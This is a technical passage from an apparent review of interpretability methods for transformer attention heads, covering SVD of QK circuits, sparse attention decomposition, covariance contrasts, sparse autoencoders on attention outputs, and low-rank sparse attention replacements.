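An example with invented numbers shows the problem for a multiple-choice question where B is correct:

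| Query feature and key feature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| answer expected, text of an option | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| answer expected, correct answer | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total score | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Among these three positions, B gets 91% of the attention. A list of pairs ordered by size would put the first row at the top, yet removing it would not change the three weights relative to one another. The solution is to split the difference between two scores, because the softmax gives

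$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}.$$

B scores 3 higher than A, and the whole difference comes from the "correct answer" pair. B scores 8 higher than a word in the question where neither pair contributes, and 5 of that comes from the first row. Both comparisons are valid, but the first explains why the head attended more to B than to A, while the second explains why it attended to the options at all.

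Makelov and colleagues mention this variant, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits relative attention without a trained dictionary. The mask's training loss accounts for competition differently. It compares whole attention patterns, so dropping a pair that cancels at every position does not increase the loss. Liu and Deng apply a softmax to the scores between one query feature and all key features in the dictionary. This ranks the key features but does not capture the competition between positions in a real text.

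Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to look for the important ones by hand. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that studying one edge at a time misses any rule that depends on competition. For example, a head could attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. The pairs at B might be identical whether or not A is present, so only a comparison with A would show why the head ignored B.

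## Finding query-key features from weights and covariances

One can also get candidate features directly from a head's weights, without training a dictionary. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts. For the QK circuit, with the square root folded in as before, it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j).$$

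Each part pairs a direction $u_k$ at the query position with a direction $v_k$ at the key position. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the pair's strength, and the SVD lists the pairs from strongest to weakest. The query directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the key directions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs because its queries and keys each have 64 entries.

The SVD pairs each query direction with exactly one key direction, as in the QK diagonalisation that Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn. But the SVD has no reconstruction error, so its 64 terms add up exactly to the score.

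### An example with two pairs

Take a head whose QK circuit is

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the vector (3, −2) at the query position and (4, −3) at the key position. Multiplying entry by entry gives four terms, 36, −9, −8 and 18, which add up to a score of 37. None of the four is negligible. The SVD splits the same score into two terms, one for the direction (1, 1) and one for (1, −1), each scaled to length 1.

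| Pair | Singular value | Query along $u_k$ | Key along $v_k$ | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 3.54 | 4.95 | 35 |

The second pair supplies 95% of the score even though its singular value is half that of the first. A pair's importance depends on the two vectors as well as the weights, so the singular values alone don't show what a head attends to. (In this small matrix, the two directions in each pair are the same. In a real head they usually differ.)

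### Sparse attention decomposition

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used the SVD to study how S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small communicate with the name mover L9 H9. They chose one or two pairs by hand in each case. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) replaced this choice with a rule. For each score, they discard the largest set of contributions that adds up to zero or less, and keep the rest. If the contributions are 9, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1, so the rule keeps 9 and 4.

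They applied the rule to 256 indirect-object prompts, wherever a head put more than half of its attention on one position other than the first token. It usually kept at most 20 of the 64 pairs, and often only 2 or 3. The number was also small on unrelated texts. Four heads show how it varies with a head's role:

| Head | Role | Pairs it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L4 H11 | previous-token | mainly one |
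| L8 H6 | S-inhibition | about six |
| L9 H9 | name mover | a larger set, with many of the same pairs recurring |
| L3 H0 | duplicate-token | a broad set |

Franco and Crovella attribute the last row to the head's task. To detect that two tokens are identical, a head must compare everything that distinguishes one token from another, which takes many directions. So a head that uses many pairs may still perform a single, nameable operation.

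A low count can also be misleading. If the contributions are 10, 9, −8 and −7, the total score is just 4 and the rule keeps only the 10, even though all four terms are large.

To check that the model uses these directions, Franco and Crovella removed one head's contribution to another only along the selected pairs. This changed the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1% and hardly changed its direction. For almost all the connections they tested, the logit difference fell when they removed the contribution and rose when they doubled it. They also traced a circuit backwards from three name movers, using one run of the model per prompt. Of the heads on its most frequent connections, 52% were in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These made up 69% of that circuit's heads.

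### When singular vectors match features

There is no obvious reason why a singular vector should match a feature. *A head could in principle spread each feature over many pairs.* *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* gives a mathematical argument for the match. Suppose that a head learns to attend when the query position has feature $x_1$ and the key position has feature $y_1$, and that no other features matter to it. After ideal training, the QK circuit has a single pair, with directions

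$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1, \qquad \Sigma_X = \sum_a x_a x_a^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum over the key features. If the features point evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ only rescales vectors, so $u$ and $v$ match the two features exactly.

If the features are unevenly distributed, the singular vectors tilt away from them. For example, let $x_1 = (1, 0)$, and let the only other query feature be $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is orthogonal to $x_2$ and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $x_1$. The head can then use $u$ to detect $x_1$ without responding to $x_2$, but $u$ is not the direction of $x_1$ itself. Multiplying $u$ by $\Sigma_X$ recovers that direction, but this requires knowing how all the features are distributed.

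The researchers also prove that the match holds approximately when the features are slightly uneven. The proof requires a measure of unevenness to be below 0.5, but for SAE features in GPT-2 small it was between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. The case for real models therefore depends on simulations. When the researchers made a toy model's features about as uneven as GPT-2's, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. But they did this by stretching the features along one random direction, and real features may be uneven in more complicated ways.

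The toy model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and is trained together with an attention head. Without the head, the features form ten pairs of opposite directions. With a head that detects one feature pair, those two features become orthogonal to all the others, because training also penalises overlap. This helps explain how several features can match singular vectors, which are always orthogonal to one another. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head detects 20 feature pairs, and each aligns with its own pair of singular vectors. The most important pairs align first during training.

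The researchers studied only one head at a time, but a real model has many heads, which may need different features to be at right angles. GPT-2 small's 144 heads all read from a 768-dimensional residual stream, so features that suit one head may overlap for another.

A head may also respond to more feature pairs than it has dimensions. When the researchers gave a five-dimensional head up to ten feature pairs, the least important ones shared the weakest singular pair, so the head could confuse them. Most singular pairs still matched a single feature pair.

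### Sparse scores as a sign of a match

In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so the researchers test a consequence of the match instead. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate the score. To account for competition between positions, they split the relative attention,

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{k \neq j} s_{ik},$$

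which is the score at position $j$ minus the average score at the other $m - 1$ positions.

In a toy model whose head detected four feature pairs, the relative attention came almost entirely from one singular pair when one relevant feature pair was present. When none was present, it stayed spread over many singular pairs, even at the end of training. Since trained weights alone do not make the score sparse, a sparse score is evidence that the head has detected a relevant feature pair.

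The researchers then followed 12 heads through the training of Pythia-160M, using one indirect-object prompt. They measured sparsity as the square of the contributions' average absolute value, divided by the average of their squares. This is 1 if all the contributions are equally large and $1/n$ if only one of $n$ is non-zero. It is 0.98 for 10, 9, −8 and −7, so large contributions that cancel don't count as sparse.

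On average, the scores became sparser during training. By the end, one to four pairs were typically enough to reach the full relative attention, although some heads stayed less sparse. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the trend, so a few large singular values can't explain it. Some of the largest contributions came from pairs with small singular values, as in the two-pair example.

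These results fit the theory but don't confirm that a given singular vector is a feature. A pair could also respond to a mixture of two features that always occur together in the prompt. This is hard to rule out because the Pythia test used only one prompt, although counts were also low in GPT-2 small across 128 varied prompts.

### Rotary embeddings

Rotary position embeddings complicate the SVD because they give a head a different QK matrix for each distance between query and key. The matrix is $W_Q^\top R\, W_K$, where $R$ is the rotation for that distance.

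*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* uses the matrix for distance zero. Rotary embeddings rotate some entries of the queries and keys quickly and others slowly. In a toy model with 16 positions, the head represented features whose role did not depend on position in the slower entries, where the rotation had little effect. The singular vectors for distance zero matched those features and the one feature pair whose importance varied with distance. The paper describes this as a preliminary study.

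*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids having many matrices by first transforming the two residual stream vectors to include the rotation. Each head then needs only one SVD, but the direction in the original residual stream that affects a given pair still changes with position.

### From a direction to its use

A singular pair shows what a head could respond to. To find out whether it matters for a particular prompt, Franco and colleagues trace what earlier components write along it. Their method, ACC++, works as follows for a head that attends strongly to one position:

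1. It splits the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and the token embedding.
2. It splits each output along the head's singular directions. One component writing along one direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
4. It removes the strongest signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form part of the circuit.

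The same steps apply at the key position. An earlier version of the method chose components and directions separately and used a linear approximation to the softmax. On the indirect-object task, ACC++ reduced the average circuit from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used only one singular direction.

To interpret the signals, a language model wrote a short description of each from the texts where it was strongest. Another test checked whether each description fitted those texts better than random ones. The descriptions did so reliably for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. To pass, a description only had to do better than chance. The median accuracies were 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in earlier work.

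The signals show that different features can lead a head to perform the same function. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover L9 H9 attends to "Kelly" because of this signal and copies the name. If the indirect object comes first, this signal can't identify it, and L9 H9 responds to more general signs of parallel structure. "Name mover" describes what the head writes well in both cases, but the signals that determine where it attends depend on the order of the names. This is consistent with the name-order features that Makelov and colleagues found in L10 H0.

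The removal step tests whether signals cause a head's attention, not whether they cause the model's answer. A head may attend to a name without affecting the prediction, for example if other heads copy the same name. Franco and colleagues therefore also removed sets of signals while the model ran, and often found a measurable effect on the indirect-object task. ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs, so the circuit doesn't show what caused an MLP to write a signal.

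### Contrasting two covariances

The SVD of the weights gives directions that someone must then interpret. Lee and colleagues instead start with a property that might affect attention and look for the directions that encode it. Like the SVD, their method needs no trained dictionary, but it does need sets of queries and keys that differ in that property.

1. For each query $q$, they collect positive keys $k^+$, where the property matches the query, and negative keys $k^-$, where it doesn't. Everything else should be the same in both sets.
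2. They multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key and average the resulting matrices for each set: $C^+ = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}]$ and $C^- = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}]$. They call these covariances, although they don't subtract the means first.
3. They take the difference, $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$, in which anything common to both sets cancels.
4. They apply the SVD to $\Delta C$. The rank of the property is the number of singular values needed for 99% of the sum of their squares. The corresponding left singular vectors span its subspace in the queries, and the right ones span its subspace in the keys.

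As an example, suppose queries and keys have two entries, each 1 or −1, for two separate properties. The first always matches in the positive set and never matches in the negative set. The second matches 75% of the time in both. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second property cancels, leaving a rank-1 matrix that points to the first entry on both sides. If the second property had matched more often in the positive set, it would not have cancelled, and the method would have mixed the two properties.

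### A test with known properties

Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task. Each input had 16 positions, each with two hidden properties and one of ten labels. The head had to find the position whose properties matched the query and return its label. They varied how many dimensions each property needed, from 2 to 6 for heads with 8 dimensions and from 4 to 12 for heads with 16.

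The method recovered each property's rank correctly when the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the head stored them in superposition and the estimated ranks were wrong. The heads were still 99% accurate in most of these settings, so high accuracy doesn't show that a head stores the properties in separate subspaces.

To test the subspaces, the researchers took the keys at the correct position and another position and swapped the parts that lie in the subspaces, much as Yao and colleagues swapped a single direction. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other position, while swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. This comparison becomes less informative as the properties' subspaces together take up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because a random subspace of that size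 then contains nearly the whole key.

### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. For one task, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. For another, they used prompts with nine objects in labelled boxes and a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" A model can find the box by the object's place in the list or by its identity, so the researchers built a separate contrast for each.

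| Property | Positive keys | Negative keys | Rank in Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | items in the requested category | items in other categories | 1 for each category |
| Place in the list | box at the matching place | boxes at other places | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | box of the requested object | box of the object requested in an altered copy | usually 9 or 10 |

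The rank of 1 for categories may reflect the method more than the model. If all the queries used for "fruit" are requests for fruit, they will be similar. With a constant query $q$, the difference is $\Delta C = q\,(\bar{k}^+ - \bar{k}^-)^\top$, where the bars denote averages. This matrix has rank 1 however many dimensions the model uses to represent fruit. The ranks for the box task are more informative, because the place and identity of the requested object varied between queries.

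A high singular value also doesn't guarantee an effect on attention. The average difference in $q \cdot k$ between the two sets is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$. If the only non-zero entry is off the diagonal, $\Delta C$ still has rank 1, but the property adds nothing to the score on average, because the query and the key represent it in orthogonal directions.

Swapping parts of the keys therefore provides the more important evidence. Lee and colleagues combined the directions for five categories and swapped this five-dimensional part of the keys between two items in Llama. Much of the attention moved from the item in the requested category to the other item, far more than with a random subspace, but some stayed. In the box task, swapping either the place or the identity moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The place directions also worked for objects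 that the researchers had not asked about when they computed $\Delta C$, which suggests that these directions represent place in general.

These results show that one head can combine two criteria, each in its own small subspace of the queries and keys. Attention scores are linear in the query, so the researchers could split each score into a part from place, a part from identity and a remainder. In one example, identity contributed more than place, but the identity subspace was also larger. The researchers removed place first, so any overlap between the two subspaces counted towards place.

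### Choosing the contrast in advance

Choosing properties in advance can leave part of these scores unexplained. Earlier work found a third way to solve the box task, in which a model has already worked out the right box and looks for its label directly. Lee and colleagues describe this mechanism but did not build a contrast for it, so it may account for some of the unexplained score.

Good contrasts are hard to build from ordinary text because properties tend to occur together. Fruits and vehicles differ in many ways besides category, such as how often their names appear in recipes, and any of these differences could end up in $\Delta C$. Swapping the resulting directions would still move attention even if the label were wrong, so the swap can't be used to detect a wrong label. It would help to test the same directions on categories that separate the properties, such as vegetables and kitchen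 tools for a supposed fruit direction.

Lee and colleagues suggest finding the components without human supervision as a next step. They expect this to be difficult because features may have different ranks, and because two components that make a head attend to the same token may be hard to tell apart. The SVD of the weights already doesn't require choosing a contrast, but it always returns one-dimensional pairs. It would split a nine- or ten-dimensional property like identity across at least that many pairs, and nothing in the weights shows which pairs belong together.

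## Replacing heads with sparse, single-purpose units

The SVD and the contrasts both analyze one head at a time, but a head may not be the right unit to study. The designers of GPT-2 small chose 12 heads per layer before training, and a layer may well learn more than 12 operations. A head may therefore do several unrelated jobs, or share one job with other heads. To avoid relying on head boundaries, researchers have split the output of a whole attention layer into features, and have trained replacement layers with many smaller heads.

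### Autoencoders on attention outputs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE per layer of GPT-2 small, instead of one per head, so that a feature could be spread over several heads. Each SAE's input is the mixture of values from every head in its layer, taken just before the output matrix and concatenated into one vector of 768 entries.

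Between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss 1% to 24% as much as zeroing it would. The researchers looked at 30 features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable.

Many features perform induction for one word. A "board" feature in a two-layer model is active on the second X in texts of the form "X board … X". The researchers wrote a simple rule for this pattern and compared it with the feature on a million tokens. Strong activations nearly always fitted the rule. In the 68 cases where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive, "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the text gave a stronger reason to repeat another word.

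To connect features to heads, Kissane and colleagues cut each feature's direction $d_i$ into 12 slices of 64 entries, one per head. Head $k$'s share of the feature is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

If one slice is 30 times as long as each of the ten shortest, and another is 10 times as long, their shares are 60% and 20%, and each of the ten shortest has 2%. These shares are only a proxy for what each head writes, because the slices come before the output matrix. A head with large mixtures and small output weights therefore gets too large a share.

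### How many heads have several jobs

The researchers then read the ten features with the highest shares for each of the 144 heads. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130, or 90%, appear to do at least two different things.

One of these heads, L10 H2, was checked without the SAE. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. On artificial texts for each task, ablating L10 H2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

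The abstract's claim that "at least 90%" of heads are polysemantic is stronger than the method can support. Ten features may cover only part of what a head does, so some of the 14 could have other functions. But features that look unrelated to a reader may be instances of one operation. For example, the multiple-choice head in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses different features in different texts. Luger and colleagues found that many of its key features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, so they have similar effects on where it attends. Someone counting functions by reading features would probably classify this head as polysemantic.

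The head in Haiku that handles years, long words and newlines is a clearer case. When Luger and colleagues plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The same plots for the multiple-choice head showed a single cloud. As a more direct test, the researchers suggest splitting a head into several heads with one behaviour each and checking that together they reproduce the original.

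### Induction heads that only look redundant

Kissane and colleagues also used their features to ask why models have so many induction heads. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, H1 and H5. H1's top features were active mainly when at least two tokens matched, as in "A B C … A B".

On random repeated tokens, H1's average attention to the right position rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with two or more. H5's was already at 0.7 with one. The researchers then took natural texts with a longer match and replaced one of the repeated tokens so that only a single token matched. H1's average attention to the right position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while H5's was still 0.43. Neither test depends on the SAE. The results suggest caution about calling two heads interchangeable just because either one is enough on a particular dataset.

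Their other result fills a gap in the account of the circuit for the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues had found that induction heads signal the position of the first "John", but had not found how the heads represent it. Kissane and colleagues removed layer 5's features one at a time and found three whose removal clearly lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated names, and their activity depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and".

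To test this, the team replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered prompt. The altered prompt had different names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. When the only change to the prompt was replacing "and" with "alongside", it retained 43%. So the signal depends heavily on the word "and", not just on which name came first.

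SAEs on attention outputs show what a layer writes but not why its heads attend where they do. Kissane and colleagues leave the QK circuits for later work.

### One function in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed that attention has its own form of superposition, with more operations than heads and each operation spread over several heads. Its example was a one-layer model that learns rules of the form "if S came earlier and the current token is A, predict C". A second rule might be "if S came earlier and the current token is B, predict D". As with "keep … in bay", a single head can't follow both rules by attending to S, because it writes the same thing whether the current token is A or B.

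The trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can follow a large number of such rules without error. The first head always attends to the current token and promotes its partner. The second attends to S if S is there, and writes nothing. If S is missing, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head. With invented numbers:

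| S earlier? | Current token | First head | Second head | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | A | +5 for C | 0 | +5 for C |
| yes | B | +5 for D | 0 | +5 for D |
| no | A | +5 for C | −5 for C | 0 |
| no | B | +5 for D | −5 for D | 0 |

Anyone who studied only the first head would conclude that the model predicts C after every A. Trained models are messier than the table, because each head implements some of the rules. After understanding the solution, the team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for it. The two heads share a function through cancellation, which doesn't require packing operations into overlapping directions.

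A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is closer to ordinary superposition. It starts with five true operations, each with its own attention pattern $A^k$ and OV matrix $W^k$, and has to represent them with two heads. Each operation gets two coefficients, $c_k = (c_{1k}, c_{2k})$, which set how much of its pattern and its OV matrix goes into each head. Multiplying this out, the two heads together write

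$$r_i = \sum_{k,l} (c_k \cdot c_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^l x_j.$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the operations themselves. The rest are interference, in which one operation determines the position and another determines what is copied from it. Five operations in two dimensions must interfere. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, each has an overlap of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the other two.

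The interference does no harm if $W^l$ reads nothing from the positions operation $k$ attends to. This is more likely when the OV matrices are sparse, which may be why the team saw superposition mostly when they were sparse. But the model mixes attention patterns that have already been computed, so its heads can have negative attention weights, which a softmax never produces.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up to the 2023 note, adds little certainty. After a reader pointed out a simpler solution to its task, one of the researchers who had worked on the paper wrote that they were much less impressed with it in retrospect. Toy models show that heads can share operations, but how often they do so in language models has to be measured in those models.

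### Head specialisation in a vision transformer

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared heads with random groups of dimensions in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For each image, they used gradients to estimate how much each of the 768 entries in a layer's attention output contributed to the model's top prediction. They added up the contributions over all patches of the image, and then within each head, to get 12 totals $c_h$. They measured how concentrated these totals are with the Hoyer index,

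$$\frac{\sqrt{12} - \sum_h |c_h| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_h c_h^2}}{\sqrt{12} - 1},$$

which is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if one head contributes everything. If three heads contribute equally and the others nothing, it is 0.70.

For comparison, Melander and colleagues randomly assigned the 768 entries to 12 groups. The real heads scored only slightly higher than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. Contributions were much more concentrated at the level of single entries. They conclude that the heads are "minimally specialized", with the important entries scattered across them.

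I would read this result more narrowly.

The index measures whether a few heads dominate on a given image, not whether each head has a clear function. If 12 heads had 12 distinct functions and every image needed all of them, the index would be 0. Summing over patches also discards where a head attends, and positive and negative contributions within a head can cancel. Melander and colleagues say this summing may not suit transformers. Their result is still evidence against the idea that each image relies on a few heads.

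### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for each attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1-8B. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, has thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active at any position. Each small head, or unit, reads one direction $w_v^h$ and writes one direction $w_o^h$. Its activity at position $i$ is a single number $z_i^h$, and the layer's output is the sum over the $K$ most active units:

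$$z_i^h = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h.$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}_i$ and the original layer's output. Because $z_i^h$ is a sum over earlier positions, a unit's activity can be split exactly into the contributions from each position.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
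| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active at a position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

He and colleagues wanted each unit's queries and keys to have a single entry too, but the error rose sharply when queries and keys were shorter than in the original heads. Giving every unit its own full-length queries and keys would require a very large number of parameters, so in Pythia 64 units share each set. The number of parameters per unit is then the same as if each unit had its own single-entry queries and keys.

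This compromise matters for the claim that the units are single-purpose, because all 64 units in a group share an attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write. He and colleagues acknowledge that a group is therefore almost an ordinary head whose value channels switch on and off separately. They still treat the units as separate heads because units in a group often have related but distinct functions, and sometimes functions with no clear connection.

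### How closely Lorsa matches the layer

In a test on Pythia-160M, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its query and key weights started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the original model's weights, and 12.4% when they stayed frozen at the original model's weights.

He et al. infer that the trained query and key weights contain information that the original weights lack. We would expect this if attention superposition is real, because an operation spread over three heads may need a pattern that none of the three has. But the extra freedom could also reduce the error by creating attention patterns that play no part in the original model, and we can't distinguish these explanations by the size of the error.

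SAEs on the same layers generally had a lower error than Lorsa. This is partly because an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to compute the layer's output from its input.

### Familiar heads in smaller pieces

In Pythia-160M, the researchers found units that resemble many known kinds of head. Some do induction, move names, or suppress the copying of an earlier word. Others continue a sequence of numbers or attend to the first token by default. Most are narrower than the heads they resemble. For example, separate units do induction for surnames, for abbreviations, and for words after "and" or "with".

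One unit does induction only for "you". Its queries depend on the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and its keys on whether "you" followed that token earlier. L5 H0 and L5 H7, both induction heads in the original model, contribute to it almost equally.

He and colleagues measured how common such sharing is by projecting the outputs of the original heads onto the units' directions and counting how many heads are needed to account for 90% of each unit. About half of the units need one head, a quarter need two, and the rest need three or more. In the main text, however, they report that about 25% are spread over several heads, which doesn't match the appendix they cite. The count depends on the threshold, because a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as shared.

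In Llama 3.1-8B, the team found units that help with arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three units move information about the first number to the last position:

| Unit | Active when the first number |
| --- | --- |
| Layer 16, unit 20791 | is between 27 and 43 |
| Layer 16, unit 20931 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| Layer 16, unit 20947 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |

Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Three other units narrow the second number down to 62 in the same way. But these functions vary with the operation. One unit is active in addition when the second number ends in 2, in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12.

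Another group of units in Llama attends from every later token back to words about a topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. Based on these attention patterns, He and colleagues hypothesize that these "thematic anchors" keep the topic available so that the model predicts words that fit it.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

He and colleagues also compared how well a language model could describe Lorsa units and SAE features in Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote a description of each from eight texts, then used it to predict activity, or the positions that contributed to it, on eight test texts. The unit or feature was especially active in half of the test texts.

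Out of 24 comparisons across the 12 layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in 15, so the descriptions are about equally good. Lorsa's main advantage is that each unit has its own query and key weights, so researchers can study why it attends to a position. An SAE feature may depend on several heads, each with its own attention pattern that also serves other features.

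### What the training constraints add

The narrowness of the induction units is hard to interpret. An ordinary induction head can copy any token because its OV circuit has many dimensions. A Lorsa unit writes in only one direction, so it can't copy both "you" and "Smith" as separate words. Training would therefore have to split a general induction head into many specialised units even if the model performed a single operation.

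Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that the general account seems to fit better. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words sound alike, and it promotes another line break. The match is fuzzy, but the OV circuit copies as it would in a literal induction head. A list of units for particular sounds and tokens could describe each case accurately but miss the rule they share.

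The number of active units, $K$, is also a choice. With $K = 64$ in Pythia, Lorsa uses 64 units at every position, however much or little the original layer does there. Checking which units recur across versions trained with different values of $K$ and random seeds would help separate the model's operations from the effects of these settings.

Most Lorsa units are never or almost never active, even after the team tuned the training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to the starting values, because attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space. Starting each group of units in the space used by one original head, with that head's query and key weights, sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved the reconstruction. But it could make units more likely to stay with a single head, so the starting values may affect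 estimates of how many operations the heads share.

The remaining error is also systematic. Lorsa and SAEs tend to make large errors in the same layers and on the same tokens, and their errors point in similar directions. He and colleagues suggest that both methods miss very rare features, or parts of the output that don't break down into a few directions. An operation that depends on these parts would be missing from the list of units. As with SAEs, the size of the error doesn't show how much it would worsen the model's predictions.

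Operations that span several layers are also difficult to study, because each Lorsa module replaces only one attention layer. In a two-layer model, He and colleagues replaced both the attention and the MLPs with sparse substitutes and traced an induction circuit through them. However, they report that early attempts failed to find Lorsa units that work together through their queries and keys, as previous-token heads and induction heads do.
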